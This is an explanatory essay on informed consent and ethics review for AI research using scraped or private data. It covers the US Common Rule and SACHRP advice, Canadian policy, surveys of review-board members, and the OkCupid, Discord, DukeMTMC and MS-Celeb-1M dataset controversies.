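# Consent and ethics review in AI research that uses scraped or private data

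## What consent and ethics review mean when the data already exist

Informed consent is a person's free agreement to take part in research after a researcher has explained what it involves. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. Both protections developed around studies in which researchers meet their subjects, such as drug trials and psychology experiments. In much AI research, researchers never meet the people whose data they use. They train and test models on forum posts, photographs, private messages and chatbot conversations that people produced for their own reasons, often years earlier. Some of this data is scraped, meaning copied automatically from websites, and some comes from companies' own records. In both cases, the research is a secondary use of the data, meaning a use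 for a purpose other than the original one.

When US departments rewrote the federal rules on human research, they observed in the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) that many studies no longer involve any interaction with people. They said the risks of such studies come mainly from the disclosure of information, and that the harm can be significant. Yet because of how the new rules define a handful of terms, most AI research on existing data can go ahead without anyone's consent.

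### What consent involves

The US rules rest on three principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and informed consent follows from it. Beneficence means minimizing harm and maximizing benefit, so a review board weighs the two. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits, so the board also looks at how researchers choose their subjects.

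The Common Rule (45 CFR 46, Subpart A) is the regulation on federally supported research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a working copy of the current version, HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Under it, a researcher normally has to get consent before involving someone in a study, in language the person understands and with enough time to think it over. The researcher must explain:

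- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will take and what will happen;
- the foreseeable risks, the likely benefits and any alternative treatments;
- how far the records will stay confidential, and whom to contact with questions;
- for riskier studies, whether compensation or treatment is available after an injury;
- that taking part is voluntary and that the person can stop at any time without penalty;
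- if the study collects identifiable data, whether researchers might later strip out the identifiers and reuse the rest without asking again.

Little of this applies to a record that already exists. Someone who wrote on a forum in 2015 could not have considered the purpose of a study that nobody had thought of yet, and cannot withdraw from a study they have never heard of. The 2017 revision added "broad consent", by which a person agrees in advance to general types of future research, but someone still has to ask for it. If a person refuses, no board may later waive consent for secondary use of their identifiable data, but people who were never asked don't have that protection.

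### One study, step by step

Suppose a university team with a federal grant scrapes 10,000 posts, including usernames, from a forum where people talk about living with depression. Anyone can read the forum without an account, and its terms of service do not restrict research. The team wants to train and publish a classifier that detects signs of worsening illness. The team will not contact the people who wrote the posts.

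The Common Rule applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Journalism, biography, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and authorised intelligence work fall outside the definition. The forum study counts as research because the team intends the classifier to work on posts that were not in its training data.

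Next the team has to establish whether its research involves human subjects. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". The team interacts with no one, so the answer depends on whether the information is both identifiable and private. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect no observation or recording, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is.

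The rule does not specifically address internet posts. The closest thing to an official interpretation comes from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS. Its *Considerations and Recommendations Concerning Internet Research and Human Subjects Research Regulations* (2013) treats whatever people intentionally post as public, unless the law or the site's privacy policy or terms of service indicate otherwise. The committee's list of "purely public sites" includes open discussion forums with no terms against research use. Under that interpretation, the 10,000 posts are not private, so the team has no human subjects and the inquiry ends.

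It ends there even though the usernames may well identify people. Whether they do so "readily" is hard to settle because the regulators never defined the word. SACHRP doubted that anyone could define it by counting the clicks between a post and a name. It also noted that the same dataset could count as human subjects research when a skilled investigator uses it but not when a less skilled one does.

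A cautious board might still treat posts about depression as private. The committee itself thought that beneficence could support more care where people wrongly believed that only a select group would read them. The team would then turn to the exemption for secondary research at 46.104(d)(4). Exempt research is research on human subjects that the Common Rule frees from most of its requirements. This exemption covers identifiable private information, with no consent needed, if at least one of four conditions holds:

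- the information is publicly available;
- the researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and will not re-identify them;
- it is health information whose use already falls under the federal medical privacy rules;
- a federal agency collected it for other purposes, and federal privacy statutes govern its use.

The forum study meets the first condition, even though its data include usernames. According to *Web Scraping for Research* (2024), boards generally either find a study of public data exempt or decide that it has no human subjects. "Publicly available private information" sounds like a contradiction, but it hardly matters to the team which of the two the board decides. An editor who later reads in the manuscript that a board found the study exempt learns that the rule allowed it. The study can reach publication without anyone having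 to find out whether the people on the forum would have agreed.

Small changes to the facts give different answers.

| Change to the forum study | Effect under the Common Rule | What the team then needs |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher messages some of the posters with questions | Interaction makes those people human subjects, and the secondary-use exemption does not cover the messages | Another exemption, such as the one for surveys and interviews, or board review with consent or a waiver |
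| Moderators admit only people with a diagnosis | The posts are private, identifiable through the usernames and not publicly available | Board review, and consent or a waiver |
| The forum is closed in this way, but the team records no usernames or other identifiers | The second condition of the exemption applies | No consent, if the team contacts and re-identifies nobody |
| The forum is closed, and the team receives posts from which someone else has already removed everything identifying | No identifiable private information, so no human subjects | Nothing under the rule |
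| The team matches those stripped posts with other data and works out who wrote them | The team has generated identifiable private information and lost the exemption | Board review, and consent or a waiver |
| The forum is open, but its terms prohibit research use | On SACHRP's 2013 reading, the posts count as private | Probably board review, though boards disagree |
| Everyone who posted has died | No living individuals, so no human subjects | Nothing under the rule |
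| A company with no federal support does the work | The rule does not apply | Nothing under the rule |

The closed forum with usernames is the one clear case in which a board has to consider consent for the scraping itself. Even then, the board can grant a waiver of consent, which lets the study go ahead without informed consent if it meets five conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. It must be impracticable to carry out without the waiver. If it uses identifiable information, it must be impracticable to carry out without using that information in identifiable form. The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Whenever appropriate, the subjects must receive further information afterwards.

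The second condition is usually easy to meet. *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media*, an article from December 2025, describes traditional consent as rarely feasible in large-scale social media research, and a board could readily accept that nobody can track down thousands of pseudonymous writers. The third condition is harder for the team to meet. If it wants the usernames only to know which posts share an author, numerical codes would work as well, so it has no case for keeping the usernames. Following the same people onto other platforms does require the usernames, but it also makes it harder to argue that the risk is minimal.

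### Who falls outside the rule

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It does not cover research that a company funds itself and conducts on its own users' data, no matter how sensitive the data are or how many people they concern. This is the largest gap for AI research, because companies hold many of the records and build many of the models. The drafters of the 2017 revision decided against extending the rule even to clinical trials without federal funding.

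A private company must follow the federal research rules when it runs a study on a federal grant, and it may come under separate Food and Drug Administration rules when it tests a medical product. State and foreign laws also apply, including European data protection law, which covers personal data whether or not they are public. In the forum study, where moderators control access and the file includes usernames, a federally funded team needs a review board's permission, but a company using the same file without federal funding does not.

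### The 2022 advice on AI

SACHRP approved a first version of its advice on AI in July 2022 and an expanded one that October. The October version, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), answers ten questions about how the rule applies. Two of the answers reject arguments that would have meant many people were not covered by the rule.

A researcher who scrapes photographs from websites to build a system that characterises human faces may want to learn only about faces in general and infer nothing about the person in any picture. The committee rejected the argument that the pictures are therefore not "about" those people, and that those people are not human subjects. It pointed out that the same argument would also apply to laboratories that collect measurements from people to establish normal ranges, yet those people still fall under the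 definition. In its view, the drafters never meant boards to decide separately whether identifiable information is really about someone.

The other argument is that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm does not aim at generalizable knowledge, and so is not research. SACHRP accepted this argument for an algorithm that will only run on the original dataset. When developers intend a tool for a wider population, the committee compared their work to developing a laboratory diagnostic test and wanted the same oversight for both.

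These answers give the people in the photographs limited protection, because the exemption covers publicly available data, including pictures on an open website. The committee thought the exemption could cover much AI research, and it described the result as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people concerned. It reasoned that people might not have posted if they had known of the later use, and that patients cannot refuse to have a medical record if they want treatment. It added that removing names protects people less than it used to, because researchers can combine datasets and infer things that nobody disclosed. The committee did not call the exemptions a mistake, but it wrote that their drafters balanced new knowledge against individual choice before large-scale data analysis was common.

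SACHRP expected boards to class the few studies that do reach them as minimal risk and to give them expedited review, in which the chair or one or more experienced members decide in place of the full board. It thought a waiver of consent "very likely" because the research would be impracticable without one. The closed-forum study, which looked like the most protected version, would therefore probably also go ahead without consent.

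Boards also compare the risks to subjects with the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge, but they should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". SACHRP expected most boards to take this to mean they could not consider harm to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. The committee objected that boards would count a study's benefits to society but not its harms. If insurers later used the depression classifier to turn away customers, nearly all the people harmed would never have posted on the forum, and the board would have had no say over that risk.

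The limit has some merit. The regulation's example is the effect of research on public policy, and a committee that could stop a study because it disliked the likely political consequences would have great power over science. SACHRP accordingly aimed its proposals more at the department than at the boards. It urged the Secretary to re-examine what "identifiable" means, distinguish more carefully between public and private, and give groups affected by AI research some voice in new guidance. It also wanted HHS to consider benefits and harms to these groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. As a warning, it cited genetic research at Arizona State University on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, which raised concerns beyond those of the individuals who had given the samples.

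### Where the rule stands now

Boards do not have to follow any of this advice. In webinar slides, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2014), the HHS office that oversees the rule, told boards that the committee's earlier recommendations on the internet were not official guidance because neither HHS nor OHRP had adopted them. The 2022 document is also a set of recommendations to the Secretary, so it has the same standing.

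These questions were still open in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the 2018 definitions and waiver conditions as the rule in force. It lists issues for policymakers, including whether protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether the rule should apply to such research at all. It also notes the concern that AI makes it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous records. Since 2018, the rule has required regulators to re-examine the definition of identifiability within a year and then at least every four years. SACHRP called that review overdue in 2022.

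The next revision may loosen the rule. HHS plans a proposal on exemptions and the oversight of ethics boards, according to the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities. The federal agenda was published online on 3 July 2026 and in the Federal Register on 14 August (LeadingAge, *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Gill (2026), who criticizes the plan in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes the department as expecting "deregulatory benefits" and wanting to redirect protection "toward high-risk activities". HHS had not published the proposal when Gill wrote on 20 September. Boards tend to regard the reuse of existing data as low risk, so such a rule seems unlikely to bring more of it under review.

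### Public data in Canada

Canada's national policy defines public data more narrowly. Research ethics boards there follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement, whose current version is the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*. Its core principles (respect for persons, concern for welfare, and justice) are close to Belmont's, and boards match their scrutiny to the level of risk.

Dawson College's *Research Activities Exempt from REB Review* sets out Article 2.2 of the Canadian rules for the college's own researchers. Under that article, research that relies only on public information needs no review if legislation or regulation provides for public access and the law protects the information, or if the information is in the public domain and the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The US exemption requires only that the information be publicly available. A Canadian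 board also has to consider how much privacy people on a depression forum could reasonably expect. This makes the Canadian approach closer to contextual integrity, the view that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared something.

Dawson College requires review once a researcher links public data to other datasets, a condition the US exemption for public data does not have. A Canadian team that matched forum posts with the same people's social media accounts would therefore need review by its ethics board. Some institutions in Canada, as in the United States, fall outside their country's rules. Some of the Canadian ones have adopted Canada's research ethics policy voluntarily, the Panel on Research Ethics notes, and researchers whom the policy does not cover are still subject to privacy law.

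### How board members judge online data

Much of the US scheme depends on how board members apply words such as "private" and "readily", and members apply them differently. Zimmer and Chapman (2020), in *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research*, surveyed US board members between November 2018 and July 2019 and received 77 usable responses. They described eleven hypothetical studies and asked respondents to predict how their own board would classify each one.

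In one study respondents considered, which is close to the forum example, researchers scrape public comments from newspaper websites to predict an election, keep the usernames, tell nobody and break the sites' terms of service. Of 40 respondents, 11 predicted that their board would find no human subjects, 8 that it would find the study exempt, 8 that it would give expedited review and 13 that it would send the study to the full board. Respondents cited the terms of service as a reason for quite different answers. The 2013 advice could support treating the comments as either public or private, since SACHRP named newspaper comments as an example of public material but also treated a ban on research use as making data private.

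When researchers instead copied newspaper comments by hand, within the terms of service, 25 of 44 respondents expected a finding of no human subjects and only 2 expected full review. The two scenarios also differ in the purpose and level of the analysis, so the terms of service may not explain the whole difference. In the third case, which is even closer to the imagined study, researchers scraped an open health forum and combined the data with tweets to predict mental health conditions. The 41 respondents split 11, 8, 7 and 15 across the same four outcomes.

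Respondents agreed more when a study involved deception. Thirty-one of 46 expected full review for a study that used a fake profile to scrape photographs from a dating site.

These are predictions from a small group who chose to answer, and they do not measure what boards decide. They fit what the respondents reported about their preparation. Of 76 who answered, 53 had no specific training at their institution on the ethics of such data, and 54 of 59 had no checklist or guidelines for reviewing it. Only a quarter thought their board's members were well versed in the technical side. An earlier study found more confidence. In 2017, according to the journalist Gary Evans, 55% of respondents from 59 US boards believed their board understood the technical aspects of online data collection, and 93% thought online data raise ethical issues.

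*From "a Fair Game" to "a Form of Covert Research"* (Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick, 2018), a qualitative study of British ethics committee members, found that those with little experience of social media research tended towards one of two fixed positions, either that researchers need direct consent or that public posts are fair game. Members who had reviewed more such research weighed the particular data and how it would be used.

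Local policies add to the variation. Saint Joseph's University's *IRB SOPP 10* (2019) places a project outside human subjects research if the user or the site has put no restriction on access, or if the data are in an official public archive without a password and the site does not forbid direct quotation. The College of Charleston's *Guidance on Research using Social Networking Sites* finds no expectation of privacy even in a private Facebook group if it has thousands of members. SACHRP's advice suggests that there is such an expectation in groups that admit only people with a particular medical condition, so one university could treat the closed depression forum as private and another could treat it as public. Fifteen institutions have joined PRIM&R's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)/Big Data IRB Collaborative Working Group* to write common guidance, including a worksheet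 for deciding when secondary use of data involves human subjects.

Many studies never go before an ethics board. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) found that, among papers on language technology that reported board approval, only seven (12%) had sought it for scraping and one for a new use of existing data. Relias Media's *For Researchers Using Social Media Data, Consent Is Ethical Worry* describes a review of 367 studies based on Twitter data, which found that 119 had gone to an ethics board and none of the 367 had asked the users for consent.

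## OkCupid and Discord: public posts released as research datasets

Two research teams went beyond studying people's online data and published them for anyone to download. One released profiles from the dating site OkCupid in 2016, and the other released messages from the chat platform Discord in 2025. Neither team asked the people concerned, and both defended the release by saying the data were already public. The US exemption for publicly available information rests on much the same idea.

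### The OkCupid profiles

On 8 May 2016 two Danish master's students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær, posted data on nearly 70,000 OkCupid users and a draft paper to the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share their work. They had scraped the profiles between November 2014 and March 2015. *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the files held usernames, political leanings, drug use and intimate sexual details. Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published* also lists age, gender, location, opinions on religion and astrology, and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions. The draft paper explored whether those answers could reveal a user's general cognitive ability.

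Anyone could find many users' photographs, age, gender, sexual identity and profile text through Google. But a person had to log in and answer a question before seeing how someone else had answered it, as Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016) explain in *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*. The scraper could not reach answers that users had marked as private.

The students left out photographs, partly because of file size and partly because facial recognition might link people to their Facebook accounts. They kept the usernames because they had forgotten to scrape the profile text, and someone could use the usernames to retrieve it. They also thought the usernames were worth studying. They later accepted that privacy might outweigh these reasons and that a future version might drop the usernames.

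No ethics board reviewed the project. The students had given their university affiliations, but they described the work as private research and said review boards cover only university research. Their only legal advice came from a friend who had taken some classes at a business school and thought the scraping was probably legal.

When someone asked Kirkegaard whether the team had tried to anonymise the data, he replied, "No. Data is already public." The students defended the release more fully in the FAQ, pointing out that OkCupid's terms warned that anything users submitted might become publicly accessible, and that most users did not choose to answer privately. One critic had compared the scraping to taking pictures in a swingers' club, but the students thought a regular pub was a better comparison because nobody there expects privacy.

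OkCupid filed a copyright claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which can require a host to remove material, and the Open Science Framework took the files down, Kirkegaard told Retraction Watch (*Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim*, 2016). He had submitted the paper to *Open Differential Psychology*, a journal he edited, which still published it that November. The Danish data protection agency sent him questions but dropped the case in July 2017.

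### Two billion Discord messages

Discord is made up of "servers", group spaces that are divided into channels and range from small private groups to ones with thousands of members. A feature called Discovery lists public servers with at least 1,000 members and lets people read their messages without joining. For *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil searched Discovery for every combination of up to four letters and numbers. They found 31,673 servers and picked 10% at random. Between 17 December 2024 and 2 January 2025, they downloaded the messages in those servers' public channels through Discord's API, the interface it offers to outside software. Old messages stay readable unless someone deletes them, so the download reached back to 2015.

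The Discord dataset held 2,052,206,308 messages from 4,735,057 users on 3,167 servers. Bots sent about 364 million of the messages. The team suggested using the data to study misinformation, moderation and mental health, and to build chatbots.

These researchers did more to protect people than the OkCupid students had. They replaced usernames with invented ones and converted message IDs and user IDs, including those inside messages, into shortened codes. They called the data anonymised but acknowledged that no process can guarantee anonymity. "Pseudonymised" is more accurate, because each person's messages stay linked under one code.

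On consent, Aquino and colleagues wrote that every group was public under Discord's terms, which users accept when they sign up. They described no attempt to ask or notify anyone. In a checklist at the end of the paper, they answered "Yes" to whether they had discussed how they obtained consent, and "NA" to a question about participant risks and ethics board approval. Elsewhere, they described communication on Discord as "semi-private" and presented this as a reason to study it.

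In Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, a Discord spokesperson said that scraping without the company's written consent broke its terms, although the researchers appeared to have tried to protect people's identities. The repository holding the files later temporarily suspended downloads at the request of the program chairs of ICWSM, the conference to which Aquino and colleagues had submitted the paper. The suspension did not affect copies people had already made, and at least one person discussing the news online had found a copy elsewhere.

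### The case for "already public"

A researcher who reads public posts does not enter a private space, deceive anyone or change what happens to the people who wrote them. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær point out that researchers have long observed people in bars and streets without asking for consent. On this view, copying a public post is just a faster way of reading it, and the person who posted it has already decided who may see it.

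There is also a public interest in examining what people say in public. Online groups influence elections and spread falsehoods, and if researchers needed consent, the people most responsible would be the least likely to give it. Companies have closed official routes to the data. *Web Scraping for Research* reports that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that gave researchers access to public posts, less than three months before the 2024 US elections. Publishing a dataset lets outsiders check a paper's results and lets people do research without an arrangement with a platform.

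Asking 4.7 million Discord users for consent would be impracticable. Those who replied would probably differ from those who did not, which would skew the results. Many people would also find a message from an unknown researcher more intrusive than the study itself.

These arguments support studying public posts much more than publishing them. A researcher can look for patterns of misinformation in two billion messages without publishing the messages. The case for scrutinising public speech is strong for a politician or a large political forum, but very weak for one person's answers about sex on a dating site.

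Whether consent is practical also depends on how much data researchers choose to collect. For *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of fan fiction, researchers wrote to each author individually, explained the project and let authors withdraw at any time. An ethics board had approved this process, and the site hosting the stories already allowed academics to collect metadata. Asking each person would work for many datasets whose makers never consider it, though not for all of Discord.

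Researchers who cannot ask users for consent can still choose not to release their data. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) used messages from Discord servers that required an invitation link. The researchers decided that they needed no formal ethics review. They also judged that users expected less privacy than in a closed group, because public search sites listed the links. They still stored the messages on an isolated server and did not release them.

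### Zimmer's reply and contextual integrity

Michael Zimmer, who later co-wrote the survey of US board members, answered Kirkegaard in a 2016 essay for *WIRED*, also published by Disruptive Tech Asia as *OkCupid study reveals the perils of big data science*. He had heard the "already public" defence before. In 2008, researchers released profile data from Facebook and tried in good faith to protect the users, but others soon worked out whose profiles they were. Zimmer replied that someone who knowingly shares one piece of information has not agreed to have it collected, combined and amplified. He had similarly argued that letting the public read a tweet need not mean consenting to researchers collecting it.

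His reply draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, information can be open to many people and still flow in a way that does not suit its setting. To apply the theory, one identifies whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it is passed on. One then compares this new flow with the norms of the original setting.

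| Part of the flow | OkCupid | Discord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and sender | Users described themselves; then two students distributed the descriptions | Members wrote messages; then a research team distributed them |
| Recipient | Logged-in users who had answered the same question; then anyone | People who opened a particular server; then anyone |
| Kind of information | Answers on sex, drugs and politics, unchanged and under the original username | Chat, including talk of mental health and dating, under a substitute name |
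| Conditions | Answer first, and delete the account to withdraw; then no conditions and no way to withdraw | Members could delete their messages; then no way to withdraw |

A departure from the norms counts against the new flow of information but does not rule it out. The last step is to ask whether the flow serves the setting's purposes, or wider moral and political values, well enough to justify the change.

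The OkCupid release does badly at every step. People answered the questions to find a partner, and they could see other people's answers only by giving their own. Publishing the answers removed that exchange and did not help anyone find a partner. The pub comparison also fails, because an observer who counts drinkers does not publish a list of them with their sexual preferences. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær replied that the Internet Archive keeps old web pages forever anyway, but a web archive does not normally join a dating site and answer its questions to see what other members said.

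Discord is a harder case. Strangers could already read these servers, and research on moderation or harassment might help communities like them. But the reposted 404 Media report *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* points out that outsiders cannot search Discord's chatrooms all at once, that the chatrooms feel less public than Twitter or Reddit, and that many users are children and teenagers. Contextual integrity could support giving vetted researchers access to such data, but it is much harder to reconcile with letting anyone download it.

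One weakness of the theory is that people disagree about the norms. One member of a 10,000-person server may see it as a public place, while another sees it as a private club. The theory also tends to favour existing habits, since any new use of data departs from them. A researcher who applies it alone may settle on the norms that suit the project.

### What aggregation, search and re-identification change

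A remark about anxiety on one Discord server means little to strangers, but combined with the same person's remarks about their school, town and job, it can identify them and reveal something they told only a few people. Spy Pet, a commercial service, scraped more than 10,000 Discord servers, linked each user's messages across them and sold access for as little as $5, according to 404 Media's *A Spy Site Is Scraping Discord and Selling Users’ Messages*. It also offered the data for training AI models. 404 Media's *Spy Site Selling Discord Messages Linked to Kiwi Farms* reported that one person in Spy Pet's files said multiple people had used the information to harass them. Spy Pet was not a research project and did not hide names, but it collected the same kind of chat as the Discord research datasets.

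*Privacy in Public?* (2023), an essay on research with social media data, argues that others can always reinterpret posts in a later context because posts are permanent and searchable. Publishing posts in a dataset makes this worse, because deleting a post or an account doesn't remove the copy in the dataset.

Replacing names offers limited protection because the text of a post can still be searched. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a dataset built from publicly archived Wikipedia discussions, warns that a motivated reader could find who wrote a comment by searching for a distinctive phrase. Access is limited to people who identify themselves and say what they want the data for. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts, comes with an agreement not to re-identify anyone, but acknowledges that re-identification is still technically possible. Such agreements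 depend on people keeping them, but they give a research team some control that an open download does not.

AI has also made it easier to identify people in anonymised data. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested publicly available models that search the web to identify the people behind anonymised text. Both it and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) report likely matches for people in redacted interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published. When told of the second study's findings, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic could give that answer because it had asked participants first, whereas the OkCupid and Discord teams could point only to their technical precautions.

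### What users think

In July 2016, two months after the OkCupid release, Fiesler and Proferes surveyed Twitter users through Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They analysed the answers of 268 people whose main account was public. In this group, 61.2% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not be able to use them without permission.

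Most of them were not hostile to research. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53.4% would agree, 13.8% would refuse and the rest said it would depend. The circumstances made a large difference to how they felt:

| Use of a person's tweets | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| One tweet, analysed with millions of others | 21.3% |
| The person's entire Twitter history | 48.5% |
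| A tweet, along with public profile information such as username and location | 55.4% |
| A tweet the person had later deleted | 63.8% |
| A tweet, without informing the person at all | 66.8% |

Each message in the Discord dataset is one among billions, which is the feature that most reassured people in the Twitter study. But the dataset can also hold years of one person's messages, and nobody told the users about it, both of which are features that worried people in the study. The OkCupid files combined profile information with usernames. The study's sample was small and almost entirely American, and it did not directly cover dating profiles or chatrooms, where people may expect more privacy than on Twitter.

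People seem much less willing to accept AI training. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as a burden and may have a conflict of interest, because quicker development can advance their careers. The respondents were mostly European volunteers recruited through email lists, social media and a survey exchange. The question also concerned companies and copyright holders, so the 90% does not measure opposition to academic research.

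The OkCupid and Discord teams both inferred from users' behaviour that the users had accepted wide exposure. But most of the surveyed Twitter users did not know about research on their tweets, so posting publicly does not show that they accepted it. Surveys cannot establish whether a study is ethical, because a majority can be wrong about the value or risks of research.

### The internet researchers' guidelines

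The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society, has published ethics guidelines since 2002. The third version supplements the 2002 and 2012 versions and covers large-scale data research, AI and the safety of researchers themselves (AoIR, 2019). AoIR asks researchers to work through ethical questions case by case, at every stage from design to publication, rather than follow a fixed list of permitted data. Researchers have greater obligations to people who are more vulnerable. When researchers cannot get consent from everyone in a large dataset, AoIR suggests asking for it at the publication stage, for instance before quoting a particular person.

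Under that approach, collecting data and releasing them need separate justifications. The OkCupid and Discord teams used one argument for both. The guidelines are voluntary, however, and Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025) observe in *AoIR Ethics in Action* that researchers without an ethics board are largely on their own. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether the country should have national guidelines for such research. Some of the 50 responses it received called for better tools for data donation, in which people choose to give researchers their own records.

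### Does breaking a platform's terms make a study unethical?

Discord's rules have banned scraping since at least 2020. Aquino and colleagues said they had followed the company's API guidelines, and they relied on its terms to show the servers were public. The OkCupid students likewise quoted the site's warning about public access, although critics said the scraping broke the same terms. A researcher cannot fairly hold users to a clause they probably never read while ignoring a clause that restricts researchers. If terms shape what users may expect, a ban on scraping gives them some reason to expect that nobody will scrape their posts.

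Still, companies often write these terms to protect their own interests. If breaking them were always wrong, a platform could block any study of its own conduct by banning it in its terms. Terms are also a poor guide to what users believe. In Fiesler and Proferes's survey, 42.7% thought researchers were not allowed to use tweets without permission, although Twitter's policy named universities among the organisations that received them. *Users' Views of Ethics in Social Media Research* (2017) argues that researchers should look beyond terms and conditions to users' expectations, safety and privacy.

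An earlier OkCupid dataset covers 59,946 people around San Francisco. OpenML hosts a version for machine learning with the ten free-text essays removed. The dataset's author got permission from Christian Rudder, the site's co-founder and president, on condition that the data stayed public. That settled the matter with the company, but it was not consent from the people in the profiles. Breaking a ban on scraping is therefore a reason to examine a study more closely, and a serious one when the ban protects users. It should count for less when researchers are investigating the platform itself and keep the users' data secure.

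## DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M: faces collected for recognition research

Software that recognises or tracks people learns from large collections of pictures in which the same people appear many times. The Discord team could replace usernames with codes, but these collections are useless without the pictures. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were two of the most widely used. For DukeMTMC, researchers at Duke University filmed people walking across campus, departing from the plan that their ethics board had approved. For MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft researchers gathered photographs of "celebrities" from the web. Both teams released their data in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019, but other researchers continued to use it.

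### Eight cameras around Duke Chapel

In March 2014, the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi and his group used eight cameras to record people walking past Duke's chapel between classes. Each camera ran for 85 minutes. The group wanted to improve software that follows many people at once as they leave one camera's view and enter another's. This is called multi-target, multi-camera tracking, hence the name DukeMTMC. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The dataset had more than two million video frames. Harvey (2021) notes in *Duke MTMC Dataset* that the team reported 2,700 people in its paper, but that the dataset's annotation file lists only 1,812.

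Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with the data available to other researchers only on request. Tomasi's group filmed outdoors and put the files on a public website. The board investigated after press reports in 2019, and Duke took the site down on 25 April. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, called the change a "significant deviation from the approved protocol". He said the university could not know how people had used the data while it was online.

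Tomasi took the blame in a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019), and apologised to everyone he had recorded. He had thought he was following the board's guidelines, but he had failed to consult it at critical moments. His group had put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, as the board had directed. The posters described the research and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody got in touch.

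The study used an opt-out. When readers asked about consent forms, The Duke Chronicle replied that Tomasi had not mentioned any (*You asked about the Duke data set study*, 2019). The newspaper also could not find a list of the people recorded, so former students had no obvious way to learn whether they were in the footage. The lack of objections is weak evidence that people agreed, because nobody knows how many read the posters. Someone who read one and didn't mind a study at Duke might still have objected to a file that anyone could download.

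Filming outdoors seems a less serious departure than releasing the dataset publicly. Schoenfeld argued that outdoor parts of the campus are public spaces where anyone may take a photograph, and the Common Rule would probably not treat walking through them as private. A board might well have allowed outdoor filming if Tomasi had asked. The public release did more damage because nobody could reverse it. If the group had given out copies only on request, Duke would have known in 2019 who had them.

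Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, and the technologist Jules LaPlace traced DukeMTMC through published papers. They verified 143 citations from China and 57 from the United States. Two Chinese military academies had used the footage, as had SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, companies that supplied facial recognition software to Chinese police. The US Department of Homeland Security also supported research with it. Tomasi said he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in who the people were. Other researchers later used the footage in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces in low-resolution images.

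### A million "celebrities"

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked researchers to build software that could name a million people from their faces. They ranked real people from Freebase, a public database of facts, by how often they appeared on the web, and called the top million "celebrities". Microsoft released some 10 million images of about 100,000 people at the top of the list, which the team believed was the largest public face dataset in the world. The team argued that recognising celebrities served the public interest. Celebrities also had enough pictures online for Microsoft to build a dataset it could share.

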